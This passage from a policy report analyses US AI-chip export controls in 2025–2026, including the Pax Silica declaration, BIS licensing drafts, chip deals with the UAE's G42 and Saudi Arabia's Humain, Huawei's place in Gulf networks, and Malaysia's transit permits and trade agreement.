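
*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August 2026, including India. Nine had joined at a June summit in Washington, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), though MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) put the number at ten.

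Some reports give a higher membership total for Pax Silica because 35 countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, but signing it does not make a country a member. The statement concerns access to AI and digital infrastructure, and favours growth over strict regulation.

The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and does not oblige signatories to adopt American export controls, inspect data centres or remove Huawei equipment. The State Department had always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors, although, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators expected a group that could cut outsiders off from parts of the chip supply chain.

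Pax Silica resembles the Clean Network of 2020, which also attracted many members by asking little of them. It may still be useful, because officials who meet regularly to discuss minerals and investment can also discuss diversion. But membership is weak evidence that a country's export controls align with those of the United States. Singapore was a founding member, yet BIS began requiring licences for AI chips sent there in November 2026.

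### The proposals and guidance of 2026

In early 2026 BIS drafted a licensing system much closer to the Diffusion Rule. Fudan University, drawing on reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios, says the size of a purchase would determine how strictly it was reviewed. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips would face light conditions. Buyers with larger projects would need the American government's approval before applying for a licence. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give security guarantees, and the buyer would have to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

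The draft was more generous on quantity than the Diffusion Rule. By CSIS's conversion, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the earlier exemption for small orders. The upper threshold equals about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the old national cap. But the draft would also have applied to close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, worried that the administration would use it more to gain leverage over allies than to protect security.

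Bloomberg reported the plan on 5 March, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's views. The Commerce Department promised that any new rule would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. By 13 March the administration had withdrawn the draft from review without giving a reason.

In May BIS issued narrower guidance on Chinese-owned buyers outside China, according to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026). Since 2023 a company headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, had needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The guidance clarified how that requirement applied. For example, a Chinese company could not avoid it by having a subsidiary in Singapore take delivery.

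### A general rule or separate bargains?

A general rule lets buyers plan. Partly for this reason, BIS published its limits for the next three years, and a company deciding whether to build in Poland or Sweden could have compared the terms. But buyers can plan only if the rule stays in place, and this one lasted four months. Separate deals are even less predictable, because nobody outside the talks knows what the next buyer will have to offer.

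In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted this kind of online access. The episode gives allies more reason to keep other suppliers available, including Chinese ones.

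Individual deals usually give Washington more leverage over each government because it can ask for whatever that government is best able to give, such as investment, lower tariffs or the removal of Huawei equipment. The Diffusion Rule offered only a doubled cap on chips in return for a fairly fixed set of commitments. But the flexibility of deals also makes it easier to trade security for other benefits. Carnegie warned that officials might give up valuable technology for minor concessions such as soybean purchases.

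Carnegie also doubted that the State and Commerce Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of agreements and decide thousands of licence applications. The Biden administration had taken months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Diffusion Rule would also have required many licences and inspections, but its exemptions and approved operators would have spared officials negotiations over each large project.

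Events since 2025 support the argument that smuggling spreads to wherever controls are weakest. In November 2026, BIS imposed licensing requirements on five countries because of diversion risks. All five had been in the middle group, and Carnegie had named Asia and Latin America as likely next routes. Washington is therefore rebuilding parts of the worldwide rule one region at a time, after smugglers have had a chance to use the gaps.

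Neither approach has been very fair. The Diffusion Rule treated countries in the same group alike, but its groups were hard to justify to countries such as Poland and Israel. Separate deals let a government improve its position, which the rule mostly did not, but they favour countries with money to invest in the United States. A poorer country with good export controls but no sovereign wealth fund has much less to offer.

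Carnegie warned in 2025 that if Washington restricted chip sales to close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, or even relax their own controls. The Diffusion Rule avoided that risk by exempting both countries, but the March 2026 draft would have revived it. Park argues that Washington should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies if it wants their cooperation to last, but so far Washington has put more effort into finding out what each government will give in return for chips.

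## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: American AI chips alongside Huawei networks

In 2021 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) walked away from talks on buying America's most advanced fighter jet rather than accept conditions that included removing Huawei from its 5G networks. Two years later its leading AI company, G42, agreed to give up Chinese hardware to keep buying American chips. In 2026 Washington let G42 buy those chips without a licence, while Huawei equipment remained in the country's telephone networks. Saudi Arabia has made similar choices.

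### The fighter jets and the Huawei condition

The UAE signed letters of agreement for about $23 billion of American weapons in January 2021, as President Trump was leaving office. The package included up to 50 F-35 fighters for $10.4 billion, 18 armed drones for almost $3 billion and $10 billion of munitions, according to the *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). Delivery was years away, so the Biden administration had time to add conditions.

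The administration wanted the UAE to exclude Huawei from its 5G network as a condition of the F-35 sale, according to Hussain's *Was there a China factor in UAE’s scuttling of F-35 jet deal*. Washington usually warned allies about intercepted messages and sabotage, but here it also wanted to protect the aircraft from Chinese espionage, as C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* reported. A 5G network has antennas all over a country, including near the airfields where the jets would be based.

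Chinese media said Washington had demanded that the UAE dismantle its Huawei 5G equipment within four years, according to DefenseMirror's *US ‘Taken Aback’ by UAE’s Decision to Suspend F-35 Sale Talks* (2021). Chinese outlets had an interest in making the demand sound harsh, but such a deadline would have made sense if Washington wanted the equipment gone before the F-35s arrived. The two governments also disagreed about Port Khalifa, near Abu Dhabi, where American intelligence officials believed the Chinese military was building an installation.

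On 14 December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official blamed "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis", according to *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration* (Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi). The embassy said the United States was still the UAE's preferred supplier of advanced weapons, according to *UAE Suspends Talks on $23B Weapons Deal with U.S* (Associated Press, 2021).

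Huawei was probably one of several causes. The official's reference to operational restrictions suggests that the UAE also disliked limits on how it could use the jets, and *Three Broken Teacups*, an article in a US Air Force journal, mentions both those limits and the pressure over China. The UAE bought French Rafale fighters that month, which The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted as a way to push Washington to drop its remaining conditions. The UAE would have had to start replacing its network long before it received any F-35s, and France was willing to sell it fighters in the meantime.

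Washington did not hold the refusal against the UAE for long, and designated the country a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. In November 2025, Trump agreed to sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, whose telephone companies also use Huawei equipment.

### Huawei in Gulf networks and clouds

The main operators in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have bought Huawei 5G equipment, though they do not publish how much of their networks it makes up. C4ISRNET reported that the UAE was still working with Huawei on 5G in early 2022, and neither government is known to have ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment since then. Huawei also opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023.

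Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data-centre operators in only five countries: Saudi Arabia, Chile, Kenya, Namibia and Norway. American companies accounted for more of the investment in most of them, but a Saudi ministry or business could still choose a Chinese cloud. The data end in 2024, before the largest American projects in the kingdom.

BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips gives Gulf data-centre companies a strong reason to avoid them, but it does not stop telephone companies from buying Huawei antennas.

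### How G42 came to drop its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres and AI systems. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials worried that G42 could pass advanced technology to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. G42 denied the allegations about its Chinese connections.

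By then G42 already needed Washington's permission to buy the best chips, because in October 2023 BIS had extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to most of the Gulf. BIS applied the requirement to existing country groups in its regulations, including one it had drawn up to control missile technology, which covered the UAE. American officials could therefore decide whether any large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi got these chips.

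G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 he said it had sold its Chinese investments. These commitments applied to G42's own business and did not bind the UAE's telephone companies.

The reasons this request succeeded are clearer than the reasons the one over the F-35 failed. G42 had far less equipment to replace than the operator of a national telephone network. It also had no alternative supplier, as the UAE had in France for fighter jets, because Nvidia dominated the chip market and Huawei could barely supply Chinese customers. If Washington had put G42 on the Entity List, the company would have lost American software and cloud services as well as chips.

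### Microsoft's investment and the assurances behind it

In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The deal gave an American company an inside view of G42's decisions, but also a financial interest in G42's success.

Microsoft and G42 backed the deal with what Microsoft called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a set of binding security commitments they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. Despite the name, the companies rather than the governments made the commitments, which mainly covered protecting American technology and controlling who could use it. Smith said Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke them. Neither company has published the full text,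 so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or whether American officials have a right to inspect.

The Biden administration gave Microsoft licences to bring chips into the UAE. Microsoft says it had to do substantial work to meet the licences' cybersecurity and national security conditions, and that it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. In September 2025, it became the first company to get UAE chip licences from the Trump administration, for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s.

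These A100-equivalent figures are larger than the number of chips involved, because the A100 dates from 2020 and Microsoft was buying newer GB300s. A GB300 has about 12 times the processing performance of an A100, as US export rules measure it. If Microsoft used the same measure, the September licences covered only about 5,000 GB300s.

Microsoft planned to spend a total of $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to the end of the decade. It expected to have spent more than $7.3 billion of this by the end of 2025, including its stake in G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). Most of the money was for data centres, Smith said in Reuters' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* (2025).

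Microsoft announced the new licences just after Trump had said that Nvidia's best chips would not leave the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Trump's Commerce Department had approved the licences two months earlier.

### The agreements of 2025

Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025 for the unveiling of a planned AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead construction with American partners under a new technology agreement between the two governments. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a G42 project with Nvidia and other American companies.

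The governments did not publish how many chips the UAE could import. Press reports that month described a preliminary understanding that it could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Under those terms, American companies would have controlled most of the computing power, even though it was in the UAE.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and to bring its technology rules closer to American ones. It had announced in March that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. BIS later put Emirati direct investment in America at more than $1 trillion, which probably includes much of this promised money. The Diffusion Rule had not made access to chips depend on investment.

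Saudi Arabia's main chip buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On 19 November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Later that day, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Humain's authorisation covered about 6% of its planned purchase. The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington at the time, and during the visit Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for his company xAI.

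Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company will not buy Huawei equipment. Like G42's undertaking, this covers only one company, so Saudi telephone operators can keep their Huawei antennas and other Saudi organisations can keep renting from Huawei's cloud. Washington has not published a licence condition that would make Amin's statement legally binding.

### Chips announced, authorised and installed

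Companies and governments have announced far more chips for the Gulf than anyone can show to be running there.

| Buyer | Announced or discussed | Authorised by Washington | Known to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | 60,400 A100-equivalents in September 2025, after earlier licences; licence-free since July 2026 | 21,500 A100-equivalents by November 2025 |
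| G42 | A fifth of 500,000 chips a year | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; licence-free since July 2026 | No published count |
| Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Some AMD systems running by August 2026; number unpublished |

Even the authorised quantities are large by earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE's ordinary licensed imports at about 13,200 GB300s over three years, and Washington authorised more than two and a half times that number for G42 alone in one day.

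Humain's construction has lagged behind its announcements. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain said that AMD chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain and Nvidia announced a deployment of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, fewer chips than the 35,000 Washington had authorised a year earlier. The deployment is due to start that quarter and proceed in phases, with most of it from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

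Builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, and engineers are testing the site, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts. If the campus needs as much power per chip as Humain's project, 200 megawatts could power around 64,000 chips and 5 gigawatts about 1.6 million, though the finished buildings are little evidence of how many chips have been installed.

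### Licence-free chips from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries that receives its most favourable treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. In explaining the decision in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS praised the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as its export controls and investment. BIS did not mention China or Huawei in the explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also described chip access as a reward for military help.

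The UAE's new status would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips throughout the country. BIS wrote an exception that kept the requirement, then exempted buyers on a published list. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that press reports of "licence-free" access were too broad.

The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American firms with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. For example, a supplier shipping Nvidia servers to Abu Dhabi needs no licence if G42 will receive and use them. It needs one if the buyer is a private bank or the state oil company, or if G42 takes delivery but an unlisted company will be an end user.

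G42 and Core42 have less secure access than the American companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that their exemption covers AI chips but not the military and other sensitive goods that the American firms can receive. The exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and BIS said that the two will have to apply again to keep their status if they have not become American companies by then.

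BIS did not explain what becoming an American company would involve. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale might not be enough, since Microsoft already owned a stake.

The condition makes sense as a way to extend American jurisdiction, since Washington could regulate an American G42 directly as well as through the chips it buys. For the UAE this would be a bigger concession than removing Huawei hardware, because its national AI champion would answer to a foreign government.

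The July rule did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment as the UAE, so Humain still needs licences. Saudi Arabia has bought American chips and accepted American partners, but it cannot claim the role the UAE played in the Iran war.

The rule also helps MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, because BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications for chips and servers involving the company. According to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a firm with ties to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Nobody has shown that the investment influenced the rule, but BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX.

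### War reaches the data centres

The Iran war made the UAE more valuable to Washington, but it also put the country's data centres at greater risk. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The damage was still disrupting services six months later. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), Iran's armed forces released a video in April naming Stargate as a target and showing how close it was to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

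The UAE has since been revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). It originally planned to use a single site of about 26 square kilometres. According to Stan's summary, it is now considering smaller sites around the country, some underground, with air defences nearby and the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

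Spreading the chips out protects them from missiles but makes them harder to supervise. An inspector can count the servers on one campus in a few days, but checking the same number at a dozen hardened sites, some of them military, would take longer and require more permissions from the Emirati government.

### The argument over building AI in the Gulf

Supporters of the agreements argue that the Gulf will buy AI infrastructure from someone, and that American suppliers give Washington more influence than Chinese ones would. Their best example is G42, which dropped its Chinese suppliers when it had something to gain from the United States. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, said the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest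 in the rule, but he has a point that approved companies have a valuable status to lose.

The weak part of this argument is the claim that China would supply the chips if the United States did not. Huawei makes so few AI chips that it could not have supplied a 5-gigawatt campus in 2025 or 2026. It could have offered Gulf governments a smaller system, and it may be able to offer a large one by the end of the decade. The threat of a Chinese alternative is therefore a better reason to build a long-term relationship with these governments than to approve hundreds of thousands of chips quickly.

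Critics worry about several kinds of leak, which need different defences. One is that smugglers could remove chips from a Gulf data centre and send them to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the 2025 agreements, dismissed this danger, arguing that modern AI servers come in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can visit and count. His argument is fair for a large campus under regular inspection but less convincing for shipments that pass through dealers on the way there, especially since the UAE is a major trading hub.

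Counting racks does not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips remotely. BIS had no general restriction on such rentals when it approved the Gulf sales, although licences for particular buyers could limit them.

Model weights are even harder to protect. An American developer that runs its model in a Gulf data centre has to place a copy of the weights there. Someone with the right access could copy them without moving any hardware, and a government could pressure local staff. Microsoft or OpenAI can reduce the risk by controlling the software and encrypting the weights, but the host country still controls the land, the electricity and the police.

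Another objection is that chips sent to the Gulf are unavailable to American data centres, and that a host government could one day use them to bargain with Washington. This objection would apply even if no technology ever reached China. The UAE's promise to fund equally large data centres in the United States partly answers it, if the UAE keeps the promise and there are enough chips for both. The Iranian attacks have strengthened the objection, because they disrupted an American company's services without anyone stealing anything.

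Nvidia may also become more careful. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts, pay more attention to compliance and make fewer showy announcements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the contracts were safe because they rest on agreements between governments.

### Which safeguards outsiders can check

The July rule is the most transparent part of the arrangement because it is public which companies may buy without a licence and when G42's access expires. The rule also keeps the separate restrictions on forbidden uses and users, so an approved company cannot lawfully pass chips to a listed Chinese buyer. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities, but it does not publish inspection results.

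Outsiders have to take many of the safeguards on trust. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain but did not publish the detailed terms. Microsoft describes the safeguards in its September 2025 licences as "stringent", but readers cannot compare them with the earlier safeguards. When Reuters raised Washington's past concerns about G42's Chinese links, Smith replied that the company now complied with American standards, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *Microsoft Moves to Magnify UAE’s AI Infrastructure and Invest $15.2 Billion*. Smith knows G42 well, but he sits on its board and so is not an independent source. No independent audit has publicly confirmed that G42 has removed all its Chinese hardware.

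Licence-free access has made G42's chips harder to track. While G42 needed licences, Washington set a maximum number of chips and could refuse the next application if the company misused the last shipment. The July rule sets no maximum. BIS can still remove a company from the list, but by then the chips may already be in Abu Dhabi. The Chip Security Act in the defence bill would help by requiring a way to check exported chips after delivery. G42's April 2027 deadline also gives Washington a chance to ask for more before it renews the exemption.

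## Malaysia and Singapore: controlling chips in transit without joining a bloc

The Gulf states needed American licences for AI chips, which gave Washington leverage. Most companies in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026, so Washington worried more about where the chips went next than about how many these companies bought. Singapore is one of the world's busiest ports and the regional base of many technology companies. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, has become one of Asia's largest clusters of data centres, partly because Singapore stopped approving new ones for several years to save land and power.

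Malaysia and Singapore trade heavily with the United States and China and try to avoid choosing between them. Neither has banned Huawei. Both have used their own laws against some forms of chip diversion, although Malaysia also signed an agreement that would commit it to much more.

### Malaysia's two 5G networks

Malaysian leaders did not at first take American warnings about Huawei very seriously. According to The Strategist's *Cybersecurity and geopolitics* (2019), Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad conceded that year that there might be some spying but asked, "what is there to spy on in Malaysia?"

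Malaysia nevertheless built its first 5G network without Chinese suppliers. In 2021 the government set up a state company, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), to build a single network and rent capacity to every mobile operator. Ericsson won the ten-year contract, worth about 11 billion ringgit, in a tender open to Huawei. Because there was only one network, the losing suppliers had no other 5G customer in the country.

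Anwar Ibrahim became prime minister in November 2022 and ordered a review of the project, which he said the previous government had not handled transparently. The review gave Huawei another chance. In April 2023 the American ambassador and the EU's envoy wrote to the Malaysian government. The ambassador warned of security risks from untrusted suppliers and said that overturning the existing model would harm Malaysia's reputation with investors. The EU's envoy also warned about the effect on European business. The EU had a commercial interest because Ericsson is Swedish.

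The government kept Ericsson's contract but ended its monopoly. In May 2023 it said it would allow a second network once DNB's covered 80% of populated areas, which happened around the end of that year. In November 2024 the regulator picked U Mobile, one of the smaller operators, to build the second network, and U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE as suppliers.

Malaysia had a reasonable argument, unrelated to China, for a second network, because operators disliked depending on one state-owned supplier of capacity. Two networks built by different companies also give some protection against sabotage, since one can keep working if the other fails. But the arrangement doesn't protect the privacy of people whose calls and data travel over the Chinese-built network, so it addresses only part of the American case.

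Washington is not known to have punished Malaysia for the decision. The main articles of the trade agreement they signed in October 2025 cover export controls, shipbuilding and nuclear fuel but do not mention 5G suppliers.

### A Huawei chip project that lasted a day

On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The announcement first said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export rules, but BIS soon removed that phrase. The guidance itself warns foreign users of a legal risk but does not say that all of them are breaking the rules.

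China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law on foreign sanctions. A Malaysian company with customers in both countries could therefore get into trouble with the United States for using Ascend chips, or with China for publicly refusing to.

Six days after the American warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to deploy Ascend-based AI servers on a national scale. A local company, Skyvast, was to install 3,000 units by 2026 and offer models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that Chinese AI systems were already spreading abroad.

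By the next day, Teo's office had withdrawn her remarks about Huawei without explaining why. The trade ministry then said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The timing suggests that fear of an American reaction caused the withdrawal, although nobody has shown that American officials demanded it. If each unit was one chip, the whole project would have used less than half a percent of Huawei's 2025 output. The government's endorsement mattered more than the number of chips, because Huawei could have used it to win other foreign customers.

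Malaysia also gave up little by withdrawing the endorsement. It passed no rule against Ascend chips, so a private company can still buy them if it accepts the American legal risk. That risk is much greater than with Huawei antennas, because a data-centre operator cut off from American goods would lose the Nvidia chips that most of its business depends on.

### The permit for American AI chips

In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said American officials wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. The pressure grew in early July, when President Trump threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods and press reports said the Commerce Department was drafting a licence requirement for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand.

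On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips "of US origin". The requirement also covers transit and transshipment, in which chips pass through Malaysia or change ships there on their way to another country. "US origin" presumably includes chips that American companies design but have made in Taiwan, because otherwise the rule would exclude nearly all of Nvidia's chips.

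The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Malaysia passed to control goods useful for weapons. AI chips were not on the act's list of controlled items, but section 12 also covers unlisted items when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse them. The exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry used this catch-all provision to act without going to parliament while it considered adding AI chips to the list.

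Since July 2025, a trading company in Johor that resells servers containing Nvidia chips to a customer in Hong Kong, for example, has needed a Malaysian permit. American law already required a licence for such a sale, but Malaysian customs officers had no clear Malaysian rule to enforce. Malaysian officials can now act against the company if it ships without a permit, which helps Washington because American officials cannot inspect cargo in Malaysian ports.

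If the same company keeps the servers in Johor and rents them to the Hong Kong customer over the internet, it exports no chips and needs no permit. Chinese companies were already using Malaysia this way. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained an AI model on about 300 rented servers. The permit rule would not have stopped them. It also does not cover Huawei's chips, which Washington has asked other countries to avoid.

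The permit's effect is hard to judge. The ministry has published no regular count of permits granted or refused, and Malaysia is not known to have convicted anyone for breaking the requirement. The lack of known convictions could mean that smugglers moved elsewhere or that nobody caught them. BIS evidently did not think the Malaysian rule was enough, because 16 months later it imposed its own licence requirement on chips bound for Malaysia.

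### What Malaysia agreed to in October 2025

Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It set the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%, with exemptions for 1,711 products. In return, Malaysia accepted many obligations, including those in two articles on economic and national security. MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* and the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) give the same text, so the argument in Malaysia is about how to interpret it.

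Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country, such as China, and considers the restriction relevant to its security, it "intends to notify" Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable for one, to address a "shared" economic or security concern.

Article 5.2 matters more for chips. In it, Malaysia promises to use its own regulatory process to bring its rules into line with "all unilateral export controls in force" in the United States. It must also stop Malaysian companies from weakening those controls or making the sales that American firms have to give up. A further clause commits Malaysia to cooperate, as far as its laws require and allow, in restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List and American sanctions lists.

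A week after the signing, MITI published its interpretation in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The table compares this interpretation with the agreement's text.

| Clause | What Malaysia would have to do | The ministry's interpretation | Problem with that interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5.1, paragraph 1: import restrictions | Match an American restriction or agree on a timetable, to address a shared concern | Talks come first, Malaysian law governs, and there is no duty without a shared concern | The paragraph requires agreement only on the timetable and does not mention Malaysian law |
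| Article 5.2, paragraph 1: export controls | Align with all unilateral American controls and prevent backfilling | The two countries will cooperate on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law | It leaves out the promise to align with unilateral controls |
| Article 5.2, paragraph 2: listed companies | Cooperate towards restricting dealings with them | No separate explanation | None, but the duty is the loosest of the three |

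The ministry has a fair point about Article 5.1, because the word "shared" would add nothing if Washington alone could decide when Malaysia had to act. But the text doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, argues that Malaysia would have to show that it did not share the American concern. The agreement has no procedure for settling such a dispute, and the United States could respond by ending the deal. Yin sees even less room to refuse in Cambodia's similar agreement, which lets Cambodia protect its sovereign interests in how it adopts a measure but doesn't let it decline to adopt one.

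The ministry's reading of Article 5.2 is much weaker. Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process" would determine how it aligned with American controls and might allow some delay, but the commitment still covers "all" of those controls. The word "shared" does not appear in that paragraph either. The ministry cites the Strategic Trade Act as evidence that Malaysia already controls sensitive goods in line with international standards. But following those standards is different from aligning with unilateral American controls, which the United States writes without the agreement of any international body.

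"In force" is also ambiguous. It could mean the controls that existed when the two governments signed, or those the United States has at any given time. In the second case, Malaysia promised to follow rules that did not yet exist, such as the restrictions on remote access that BIS issued in November 2026.

If Malaysia cooperates, Article 5.2 provides that the United States "may" take this into account when it applies its export controls, which could help Malaysian companies obtain chip licences. The United States doesn't have to do this, while nearly all of Malaysia's commitments use the word "shall".

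### Objections in Malaysia and from China

The security clauses drew criticism from the opposition and the government's own side. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" because it would require Malaysia to block Chinese or Russian goods whenever Washington did. Hassan Karim, a member of the prime minister's party, called the whole agreement an act of surrender, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* (2025). Wong Chen, from the same party, chaired a parliamentary committee that planned a hearing on the agreement and hoped to soften some of its clauses.

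Zafrul told parliament that the agreement was "the best possible outcome" for a trading nation dealing with its biggest export market. MITI put Malaysia's exports to the United States at almost 199 billion ringgit in 2024, including 56 billion ringgit of semiconductors. It warned that Malaysian goods would face a tariff of at least 24% without an agreement. The consultant Samirul Ariff Othman told The Nation Thailand that governments sign such deals because signing is cheaper than being sanctioned.

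In November 2025 China's commerce ministry also objected, telling Malaysian officials that it had grave concerns about parts of the agreement and urging Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner overall, so this was a serious warning, though Beijing announced no specific retaliation.

Malaysia risked less by controlling American chips in July than by signing this agreement. The July permit covers a narrow type of goods and is based on a Malaysian law that applies to every destination. Article 5.2 would tie Malaysia to controls that the United States openly aims at China, including any controls on goods that Malaysian companies make.

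### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement has been signed but does not appear to be in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date.

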